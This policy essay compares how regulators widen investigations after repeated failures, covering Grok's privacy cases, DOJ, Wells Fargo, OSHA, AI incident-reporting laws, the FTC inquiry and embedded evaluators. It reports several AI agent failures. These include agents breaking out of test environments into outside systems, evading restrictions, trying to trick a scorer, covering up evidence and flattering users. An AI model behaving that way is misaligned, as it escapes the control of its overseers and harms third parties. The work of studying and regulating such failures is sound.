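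| July 2025 | A new version, Grok 4, looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions | The model had reasoned that it should find out what xAI or Musk thought |
| August 2025 | Google had indexed hundreds of thousands of chats that users had shared by link | No detailed public explanation appears to exist |
| November 2025 | Grok praised Musk absurdly, for example as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James | Users had manipulated it with adversarial prompts |
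| December 2025 – January 2026 | Grok produced huge numbers of sexualized images of real people, including children | "Adversarial users" had found ways around the safeguards |

Most of these explanations are plausible individually, but some of them point to a shared cause. By xAI's own account, someone had changed the live prompt without approval in both February and May. After the May failure, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to do this without review, but a harmful update still reached the public in July. Three failures in five months are good evidence that xAI had poor control over changes to Grok. A regulator with a rule about repeated failures could have opened a wider inquiry after the second one in May.

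The remaining failures fit less well. Looking up Musk's opinions may have been a tendency of the model itself, and the exposed chats resulted from how a sharing feature worked. Describing everything in the table as careless product development would explain very little.

### What the regulators examined

The sexualized images prompted inquiries in several countries. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million of them in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children. The privacy regulators of Ireland, Britain and Canada all focused their inquiries narrowly on this problem.

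| Regulator and opening date | Companies | Subject | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, January 15, 2026 | X Corp. and xAI | Consent for sexualized deepfakes, and whether making them was an appropriate use of personal data | Both companies broke the law; the matter was unresolved in June 2026 |
| Britain, February 3, 2026 | X's Irish company and xAI | Use of personal data in Grok, and its potential to produce sexualized images and video | None found |
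| Ireland, February 16, 2026 | X's Irish company | Creating sexualized images with Grok and publishing them on X | None found |

The British Information Commissioner's Office (2026) is investigating both the developer and the social network. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) is investigating only X's Irish company and Grok's functions within X. It opened this inquiry separately from its existing one, which began in April 2025 and concerns whether X lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok's models.

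Canada had likewise been investigating X since early 2025, after a complaint about AI training, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Faces Probe by Canada Over Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026). The commissioner announced in January 2026 that he would expand the investigation to cover deepfakes. The findings he published in June cover only sexualized deepfakes.

Those findings, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), are the most informative result so far. PIPEDA is Canada's federal privacy law for businesses. The companies argued that users were responsible for the images they requested. The commissioner replied that because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially, they were accountable for making sure the people shown had consented.

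The investigation was narrow but traced the problem to decisions made before launch. X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora, an image model introduced in December 2024. It did not update the assessment for Aurora's replacement, Grok Imagine, until March 2026, eight months after that model's release and well after the scandal. xAI saw no need to assess @Grok separately because it considered the account another way to reach existing features. But images that @Grok makes in a public thread are public by default, and most of the reported abuse happened there. The company had also rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk.

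The companies said they started working on the problem on December 28, but xAI took more than ten days to introduce its main technical restrictions. X Corp. later told the commissioner that the changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not say what number had halved, and xAI gave no measurements for its separate app and website.

The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, and he has no power to fine them or order them to comply. But they accepted his broader recommendations: annual outside audits of Grok's safeguards, regular monitoring, and a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products, including problems unrelated to deepfakes. They also promised quarterly reports with evidence. The audits must include statistics on how well the safeguards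 work, which should make them harder to pass with paperwork alone than Facebook's early assessments were.

This took less than five months, while the joint investigation of OpenAI took more than three years. The narrower subject probably made it faster, though the OpenAI case also involved four regulators and a difficult legal question about training data. Like the Tempe investigation, the Canadian findings show that an inquiry into one failure can lead to a remedy for the whole company.

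None of the three regulators appears to have examined the series of failures. One reason is that the law limits privacy regulators to investigating what a company does with personal data, and Grok's remarks about Hitler mostly fall outside that. The exposed chats were a privacy problem, but none of the inquiries into sexualized images covers them.

Examining a smaller series of failures was well within the regulators' powers. In May 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that people were asking @Grok to undress women in photographs and that it often responded by showing them in underwear or bikinis. In August a reporter at The Verge found that Grok Imagine's "spicy" setting produced topless video of the singer Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. The Canadian commissioner's timeline covers each release of the image features but leaves out both reports. If regulators had treated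 these failures as near misses or incidents, they could have asked for an updated risk assessment months before the "Edit Image" button appeared in December. They could have done so by acting on the first or second failure of the same kind, without investigating everything xAI does.

### Acting before a failure

Privacy regulators can also influence a whole company by questioning its plans before it carries them out. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a voluntary process in which the commission reviews AI products before they launch in Europe. According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, the commission reviewed OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent this way in 2025, asking for a demonstration and obtaining clearer information for users.

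The results can come quickly. In November 2026 X confirmed that, at the Irish commission's request, it had stopped training models on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people (EconoTimes, *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, 2026). On December 4 the commission announced that several companies had dropped plans to train AI on private messages that their agents could read, after weeks of discussion rather than years of investigation (Data Protection Commission, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, 2026). In Britain the Information Commissioner's Office secured changes to data practices at ten AI developers (Stan, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, 2026).

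Outsiders can't easily check whether the companies keep these promises. The Irish commission says it will take further action where necessary, and its power to fine probably makes companies more willing to agree. Reviewing plans also works best for decisions that companies make deliberately, such as what data to train on. A regulator reading xAI's plans would not have foreseen that Grok would praise Hitler. But a regulator who read xAI's risk assessment before launch could have challenged the company's view that sexualized deepfakes were a low risk.

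## How regulators treat companies that offend again

The privacy regulators that investigated Grok did not treat its failures as a series, but other enforcers have rules for doing so. American prosecutors weigh a company's past misconduct when they decide whether to charge it. Bank supervisors can restrict a whole bank after failures in a few of its businesses, and workplace safety inspectors can extend an inspection from one of an employer's sites to its others. All of them first have to decide which earlier failures to group with the new one.

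### Which past offences count

In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, told federal prosecutors to consider a company's whole record of misconduct, whether or not it resembled the current case. The record included criminal, civil and regulatory actions, at home or abroad, against any part of the corporate family. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, Monaco said that 10 to 20 percent of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal resolutions involved companies with a previous resolution. A resolution can be a conviction or a settlement, such as a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the company meets its terms.

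The case for counting every past offence is that weak management can produce offences that look unrelated. A bribe in one country and a falsified safety test in another may both come from executives who reward results and ignore how staff get them. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2022), which represents business, objected that Monaco's policies "do not appear to be supported by data". Her figure doesn't answer this objection, because it shows how many cases involve repeat offenders but not how likely a company is to offend again or whether harsher treatment would stop it. At least 80 percent of the significant cases also involved companies with no earlier resolution, so a policy aimed at repeat offenders would have come too late to prevent most of those cases.

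A year later, Monaco (2022) narrowed the instruction in *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies*. She told prosecutors to give less weight to criminal resolutions more than ten years older than the conduct under investigation, and to civil or regulatory ones more than five years older. Offences by a distant affiliate with separate managers and compliance staff would also count for less, as would misconduct at a business the company had since bought, if the new owner had dealt with the root cause. Recent American criminal cases and misconduct under the same managers would count the most.

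The Department of Justice sets out its current rule in the Justice Manual, the handbook for federal prosecutors. The rule lists ten factors, several of which test whether two offences are related. Prosecutors consider whether the offences involved similar conduct, the same people or the same root cause, and whether both reflect broader weaknesses in how the company follows the law.

These tests can give different answers about the same two events, such as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 and its agents' attack on Hugging Face in 2026. The conduct was completely different, and public accounts don't establish whether the same managers were responsible. The root causes overlap at most loosely, in that both involved models pursuing approval or a score in ways OpenAI had not intended. But in both cases the work went ahead despite a warning, from testers in the first and from a monitoring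 tool in the second. An investigator would treat the events as unrelated if matching them by type of harm, but would have a reason to look further if matching them by how the company handled warnings.

A newer policy partly avoids the problem. On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice announced its first corporate enforcement policy for nearly all criminal cases. Companies that report and correct their own misconduct and cooperate with investigators can normally avoid prosecution, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as "corporate recidivism". According to DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), recidivism covers any criminal resolution in the last five years, and older ones if the same entity committed similar misconduct. Prosecutors therefore don't have to show that a recent offence is related to the new one. The five-year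 limit is arbitrary, but it is much harder to dispute than a judgement about root causes.

When prosecutors find a pattern, they can refuse the company another lenient settlement. The Justice Manual discourages repeated deferred or non-prosecution agreements, particularly when the earlier misconduct was recent, was similar, or involved the same executives, and a senior official must approve each repeat agreement in writing. Prosecutors can also require a monitor, an outsider who checks the company's reforms, though the Justice Department has been using monitors less. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that the department will not impose one on a company that reports its own misconduct and cooperates fully.

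Companies may hide repeat failures if a second one triggers a wider inquiry. One way to discourage this is to reward disclosure. Under the Justice Manual, prosecutors should credit voluntary disclosure even by companies with earlier resolutions. But a company's record can still keep it from getting the best terms, so its lawyers have to weigh the reward for reporting against the chance that nobody will find out.

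On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance on judging compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. The department added no legal duties but told prosecutors to check whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its staff and its AI did (Robinson, 2026). Prosecutors may give a company credit for catching and fixing a problem quickly, even if its program did not prevent it (Smalley, 2026).

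Unexpected behaviour by an AI system is not a crime in itself, according to the guidance. An AI developer could therefore have years of serious incidents and no criminal record. AI investigators would get more use from the department's tests by applying them to incidents and near misses instead of convictions and settlements.

### Wells Fargo

The case of Wells Fargo, one of America's largest banks, shows what regulators can do once they decide that a company's separate violations have a common source. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in fines, less than one percent of its profit that year, because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission. It later estimated that they might have opened as many as 3.5 million such accounts.

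| Date | Part of the bank | What regulators did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Retail branches | Imposed $185 million in penalties over the fake accounts |
| February 2018 | Whole company | The Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets and required better governance |
| April 2018 | Mortgages and car loans | Imposed a $1 billion penalty |
| December 2022 | Car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts | Reached a $3.7 billion settlement covering more than 16 million accounts |
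| June 2025 | Whole company | The Federal Reserve lifted the cap |
| March 2026 | Whole company | The Federal Reserve ended the rest of its 2018 order |

On the surface, the car-loan case had little in common with the fake accounts. Since 2005 Wells Fargo had bought insurance for borrowers who had none and added the cost to their loans. It kept charging hundreds of thousands of them after they had bought their own. According to Reg Report's *Fed drops 2018 Wells Fargo enforcement order* (2026), the bank admitted that the extra cost could have contributed to at least 27,000 customers defaulting and having their cars repossessed.

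A wider inquiry in 2016 probably would not have prevented this, because the bank ended the insurance program that September, the same month it settled over the fake accounts. The inquiry might have got customers their money back sooner. It could also have looked for complaints that were piling up in the bank's other businesses without senior managers acting on them. That failure to act is a more plausible shared cause than sales targets.

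The Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, acted on that broader view. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), it announced that the bank could not grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and controls. It also announced that the bank would replace four directors. The Fed had never imposed a cap like this before, according to Reuters (2026).

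### What the cap changed and what it cost

The cap became more expensive for Wells Fargo every year, whereas a fine costs a company the same amount however slowly it reforms. The conditions for lifting it were also clear. The bank had to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of the changes. The Federal Reserve (2025) then did its own assessment before lifting the cap. It kept the rest of the order in place until March 2026, because the bank first had to complete a second outside review and show that the improvements were effective (Federal Reserve, 2026).

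Wells Fargo executives at first expected to satisfy the Fed by the end of 2018, Banking Dive reported, but it took more than seven years. Michael Barr, a Fed governor formerly in charge of supervision, attributed the eventual success to management, the board and strict supervision, and warned that all three would have to continue, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). By March 2026 the bank had no public consent orders outstanding for the first time in at least 15 years, Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reports.

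That is good evidence that a company-wide restriction can keep managers working on reform long after press coverage ends, but weaker evidence that the restriction reduced violations. In December 2022, almost five years into the cap, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) accused Wells Fargo of a "rinse-repeat cycle of violating the law". The CFPB fined it $1.7 billion, on top of more than $2 billion for customers. Rohit Chopra, by then the bureau's director, said the bank's efforts to grow and launch products had delayed reform, according to Insurance Journal's *Wells Fargo to Pay $3.7B for Illegal Conduct That Harmed Customers* (2022). The cap limited the bank's total assets, so managers could still pursue growth in individual products.

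Senator Warren argued that continuing misconduct showed Wells Fargo had not reformed and that the Fed should keep the cap. When the Fed lifted it anyway, House Financial Services Committee Democrats pointed to later cases, including a lawsuit over fraud on the payment service Zelle and a $35 million fine for failing investment clients. This evidence is mixed, because much of the conduct in the 2022 settlement predated the cap and the CFPB had dropped the Zelle lawsuit in March 2025. No one can observe how the bank would have behaved without the cap. A new chief executive also arrived in 2019, and his changes may have mattered as much as the cap.

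The costs are easier to estimate. By August 2020 the cap had cost Wells Fargo about $4 billion in profits, according to a Bloomberg estimate that assumed the bank would otherwise have grown as fast as the industry. In InsuranceNewsNet's *What’s next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*, Siddharth Vij, a finance professor who co-wrote a study of the cap, said it cost the bank deposits equal to 2.2 percent of the total at all banks. After the cap ended, loans in the bank's corporate and investment banking business rose 14 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Freed from Asset Cap, Wells Fargo Ramps up Lending*.

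The cap could also block useful work. In April 2020 the Fed had to relax it so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

A regulator could impose something similar on an AI developer by forbidding it to release more capable models until an outside reviewer confirmed that its testing had improved. The FTC's proposal to pause Meta's new products works the same way. But seven years is many generations of AI models. A developer held back for even one year might lose its place among the leaders, and its customers would move to rivals whose practices might be no better. The penalty is severe enough that the threat of it would give managers a very strong reason to reform, but a regulator might hesitate to impose it.

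### A registry of repeat offenders

Regulators can act on a pattern only if they know about the earlier cases, which may be in the files of several agencies and states. In June 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule to list such cases in one public registry. Financial companies other than banks would have to register final orders against them for breaking consumer protection laws. At companies the bureau supervised, a senior executive would have to report each year on whether the company was complying with those orders.

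Because banks were exempt, Wells Fargo, which Chopra called a "corporate recidivist", would not have had to register. The bureau reasoned that bank supervisors already collected and published their orders. National Mortgage Professional's *'Rinse-Repeat Cycle'* lists the earlier actions against the bank over student loans, mortgage kickbacks, fake accounts and car loans. Its regulators knew this record well but had trouble deciding how to respond.

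The registry did not last long enough to show whether it would have prevented repeat violations. The first registration deadline was in January 2025, shortly before the Trump administration took over the bureau. In April the new leadership said it would not prioritise action against companies that failed to register, and in October it rescinded the rule, having concluded that the benefits to consumers were too speculative to justify the costs.

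A similar registry for AI would have helped the regulators who looked at Grok, since they worked in different countries and under different laws. It would need to include incidents and fixes as well as formal orders, because AI developers have few orders against them.

### From one workplace to the whole employer

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety law, applies a more mechanical rule to repeat offenses. It can classify a violation as "repeated" if it has cited the same employer for a substantially similar hazard within the past five years, including at another site under federal jurisdiction. The maximum penalty is then ten times the maximum for a serious violation.

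The agency also runs a Severe Violator Enforcement Program, which it started in 2010 and expanded in 2022. An employer can enter it after an inspection that finds at least two willful or repeated violations involving grave hazards, or after a death connected with a single willful or repeated violation. Inspectors must then reinspect the site. If they have reason to suspect a broader pattern, they can also inspect the employer's other workplaces. The employer normally stays in the program for at least three years after correcting the hazards, or two if it adopts a full safety management system under a settlement.

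This is close to the graduated approach, with stated triggers and low-effort checks before any company-wide remedy. But a rule for widening an inquiry is useful only if staff apply it. In a 2009 audit of the program's predecessor, the Labor Department's inspector general found that OSHA had not followed the requirements in 97 percent of the qualifying cases sampled.

OSHA can also turn separate cases into a settlement that covers a whole company. For years its inspectors cited the discount chain Dollar General for blocked exits and dangerously stacked goods at one store after another. In July 2024 the company agreed to pay $12 million and to make changes across its stores under federal jurisdiction, including reducing inventory, hiring more safety managers and bringing in an outside auditor. If inspectors found a blocked exit, the store would usually have 48 hours to clear it before the company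 could owe $100,000 a day, up to $500,000.

Reducing inventory is an organizational remedy that an inspector can see. Each store manager could have cleared the exit and passed the next inspection, but boxes would have blocked the exit again if head office kept sending more stock than the storeroom could hold. The AI equivalent might be a limit on how many training environments a developer can use before its staff vet them.

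No controlled study appears to have tested whether these settlements or the severe violator program reduce injuries.

### What inspection studies can show

Research on single inspections is much better. Inspectors usually go to dangerous workplaces or arrive after an accident, so a later fall in injuries may be luck. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoids this problem by studying workplaces in high-hazard industries that California had chosen at random for inspection. It compares 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

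Injury rates fell 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent. The researchers found no sign of harm to jobs, sales or the companies' survival.

This is some of the strongest evidence that outside scrutiny prevents harm, but it comes from visits to individual sites, not company-wide inquiries. Supporters of narrow investigations can cite it to show that a modest inspection with specific findings is worthwhile. It can't show whether a company-wide inquiry would have prevented more or fewer injuries for the same money.

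In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel later examined a federal OSHA program that had also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection reduced serious injuries by an average of 2.4 over five years, or about 9 percent. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented about twice as many injuries by using a statistical model to choose which workplaces to inspect. Past failures therefore help regulators decide where to look, but a simple count of them is probably not the best guide.

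Publicizing one company's case can also change how others behave. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied OSHA's practice of issuing press releases about penalties above a certain amount. He compared cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it, which should otherwise have been alike. After a press release, other workplaces nearby in the same industry complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single release did. If AI developers respond similarly, publishing a good investigation of one model could improve practices at several companies that were not investigated.

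### Allowing for the size of a company

Large companies object that they will always look like repeat offenders. A bank that serves a third of American households will break more rules than a small one, even if it is equally careful. The Justice Manual acknowledges this for highly regulated industries, where prosecutors compare a company's regulatory history with that of similar companies.

The objection is right about raw counts, and investigators can correct for it by using rates. Suppose that inspectors across an industry find an average of 4 serious violations per 100 inspections. These two companies are invented:

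| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections in five years | 1,000 | 60 |
| Violations found | 30 | 6 |
| Violations per 100 inspections | 3 | 10 |
| Violations expected at the industry's rate | 40 | 2.4 |
| Found, divided by expected | 0.75 | 2.5 |

The large company has five times as many violations as the small one, but its violation rate is below average. The small company has two and a half times as many violations as expected, though chance could explain some of the excess. If violations occur independently, an average company with 60 inspections has about a 4 percent chance of having six or more. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for one company chosen in advance, but a regulator that screens 100 average companies of this size should expect about four of them to reach six.

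A fixed trigger has the opposite problem. If two violations were enough to open a company-wide inquiry, a company with an average violation rate would have about a 6 percent chance of facing one after 10 inspections and would almost certainly face one after 1,000.

A large company can still be important even if its rate is low. A company-wide reform that cut violations by a third would prevent ten at the large company and two at the small one. Investigators need the rate to judge whether a company is unusually careless and the total to judge how much harm a reform there could prevent. A company with an ordinary rate can therefore still be the best place to start.

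For AI, the right denominator depends on the type of failure. Investigators could count harmful answers per million conversations, escapes per thousand agent runs, and botched launches per release. ChatGPT has so many users that a high number of complaints alone is weak evidence that OpenAI is more careless than a smaller rival.

The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. Anthropic found its four break-ins by searching its own records. A developer that didn't search could report none, so a regulator that ranked developers by reported incidents would punish the one that did. To compare developers fairly, an outside investigator could examine the same number of randomly chosen transcripts of similar work at each one, using the same definition of an incident.

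## Which scope current law and access allow

Outside investigators need a right to see developers' records to compare them fairly, and few people have that right. California, New York and the European Union do not require an independent investigation after an AI incident. Their reporting laws cover little except severe harm, so outsiders depend mostly on consumer protection law and on invitations from developers.

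### When a developer must report

California passed SB 53 in 2025, a year after the governor vetoed its earlier AI safety bill. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of event that qualify:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
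- A catastrophic risk, meaning one of mass casualties or enormous damage, comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition of an incident. An earlier version set a much higher threshold, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

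The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event that causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Its fixed reporting deadlines apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines for those reports.

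| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that triggers a report | A critical safety incident | The same as in California | A serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Do near misses count? | Only if a model deceives its developer and this shows a higher catastrophic risk | The same as in California | Generally not |
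| Does internal use count? | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Unclear for models that the developer never releases in the EU |
| Who can look into the wider company? | The attorney general, to enforce the law | The attorney general, and a new office that will oversee developers | The EU's AI Office, to enforce the Act |

The AI Office has the strongest powers of these bodies. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and fine the developer. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an inquiry into whether a company complied could examine procedures it uses for every model. SB 53 gives California a narrower basis for such an inquiry. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek penalties from a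 developer that violates its own framework.

Enforcing a law is different from explaining an accident, because a developer could follow its published framework exactly and still have a failure that the framework did not anticipate.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

California officials said OpenAI did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI. Their position fits the wording of SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, so neither theft of weights nor loss of control would have qualified, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

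Whether the incident counts as deception is less clear, because deception is the only part of the definition that does not require actual harm. OpenAI's agents evaded its restrictions and looked for ways to trick its scorer during a test of hacking rather than of deception. But the behaviour would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer judges that first, usually before anyone outside has seen the evidence, and has an obvious interest in the answer.

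The European rules worked somewhat better. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and the attack could qualify as one. According to GovAI, OpenAI did notify EU authorities. But no rule required an outside investigation or required the company to routinely share the lessons with other developers.

High thresholds are reasonable if the aim is to warn emergency services about imminent danger, but they are badly suited to an investigator who wants to widen an inquiry when failures recur. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in May, their takeover of Artifactory in June, and Anthropic's four break-ins would probably not have qualified as critical safety incidents. A state official reading only mandatory reports might have seen no failures at either company.

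In October 2026 the Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the damage. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) describes this as a response to Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had misused government systems. Immediate reports from the whole industry could reveal patterns that state laws miss. However, a duty to report and repair does not require anyone to find out why an incident happened.

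### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC is already looking beyond single incidents. On September 30, 2026, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). The agency had not yet disclosed the inquiry's scope (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety*, 2026).

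On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas and let the agency gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. A spokesperson confirmed that they concerned possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Most of what is known about their contents comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Curi. Each demand is more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organizations.

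Its legal basis is a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits do not outweigh the injury.

Investigators in a deception case can examine a company's practices in depth without learning what went wrong technically. Suppose a developer advertises that it securely isolates its models during hacking tests. FTC lawyers would compare that claim with what the company's staff knew. They might read years of alerts, test reports and launch approvals covering many models. If those records showed that managers knew the isolation kept failing, the lawyers could win without rerunning the model or learning whether an agent broke out because of a flawed training environment, a misleading prompt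 or the model's tendency to take reckless actions.

An unfairness case would bring investigators closer to the cause, since they would have to connect a practice to a likely injury. But they could still stop once they found that the company had skipped an obvious precaution. The attack on Hugging Face also fits awkwardly under consumer law, because the direct victim was another company, not someone who had bought OpenAI's products.

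The likely remedy is broad. The FTC could negotiate a consent order that requires a safety program for all of a company's models, as it did for Facebook's privacy practices. If nobody had established the technical causes, the order might require the company to carefully document the wrong things. The FTC could reduce that risk by hiring specialists to reproduce the failures before it settled.

Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, might also affect the inquiry's direction. Walker reports that he helps lead the Super Intelligence Force and has accused AI companies of frightening the public to win rules that would block smaller competitors. An investigator with that concern might look harder at what companies say about danger than at why their tests failed.

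State attorneys general can use similar laws. By June 2026, a coalition of them was investigating OpenAI and had requested information on many topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). On October 14, a group of attorneys general sued the company for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Such a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, but the lawyers will seek the records that help them prove a violation.

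### What GovAI would change

In the GovAI brief, Zaheed Kara argues that the public learned of recent incidents only because researchers, government testers, AI developers and the companies that agents had attacked chose to reveal them. His seven recommendations for American state laws and the EU's rules support different approaches to scope.

| Recommendation | What investigators would gain | Approach it helps most |
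|---|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | A record of repeated failures that did no harm | Starting narrow and widening |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Reports about models that customers never see | Investigating the organization |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | An outside account of each serious event | Investigating one system |
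| Make it easier to identify which agent acted | A reliable link between an event, a model and its developer | Investigating one system |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Evidence that still exists when the inquiry starts | Investigating one system, or the organization if the data include management records |
| Pilot safe harbors for early, candid reports | Information that companies might otherwise hide | Starting narrow and widening |
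| Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share lessons across the industry | Evidence of failed repairs, and warnings for other developers | All three |

None of the seven directly calls for a company-wide investigation, but together they would supply most of the evidence needed to justify one. If California had required reports of near misses in training, OpenAI might have had to report the agents' message board in May, and the June break-in would have looked like a recurrence.

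The rule on preserving data should cover records of who approved or resumed a test, as well as transcripts and model versions. These records also need to be protected from the agents. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as other critical security systems.

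Requiring independent investigations would probably do the most to improve our understanding of what causes AI incidents. It would also be the hardest recommendation to carry out, because someone has to decide which incidents are serious enough to investigate, find qualified investigators and give them access, which currently depends on the developers.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported giving independent evaluators access like an employee's (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

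Anthropic began with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff were getting employee-like access and likened them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm, both of which have less access and narrower publishing rights.

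This arrangement could suit an organizational investigation because an evaluator who stays for months can see staff dismiss the same kind of warning about two different models. A visitor studying one week of transcripts would miss that. METR had wanted to work this way for some time, and planned regular assessments of each company "as an entity" instead of a single model, which it intended to combine into a judgement about the whole industry (METR, 2025).

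METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is an early sign of what the public will learn from such access. The team interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. Chan and Huamani report that METR found the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. This criticism suggests that Anthropic did not use its power to redact simply to suppress unwelcome conclusions.

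Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

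METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders lose more by relying on METR's account than they would if the evidence had only one reasonable reading. METR's own researchers disagreed about some of the estimates, and no outsider can check how they weighed the evidence.

Earlier redactions were much less of a problem. Anthropic made five in a March review of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR (2026) judged that publishing those passages would have had some downside for the company without greatly improving public understanding of the risk. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic could have vetoed publication in the October review of another risk report, but it made no redactions.

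The subject of a review may affect what the public sees as much as its formal terms do. An account of what one agent did on one day contains few secrets that would help a competitor. Training methods are much more valuable, so an investigator who traces a failure to them will have more trouble publishing the evidence. A deep investigation of a single model would also face this problem, but a company-wide inquiry is likely to collect more of this sensitive material.

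OpenAI has been more cautious. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four areas of work: whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. In a six-week pilot, Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to *Announcing an Embedded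 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Both pilots can examine practices that OpenAI uses for several models, so they are broader than an investigation of one release. But neither focuses on how managers respond to warnings, which was a large part of what went wrong before the Hugging Face attack.

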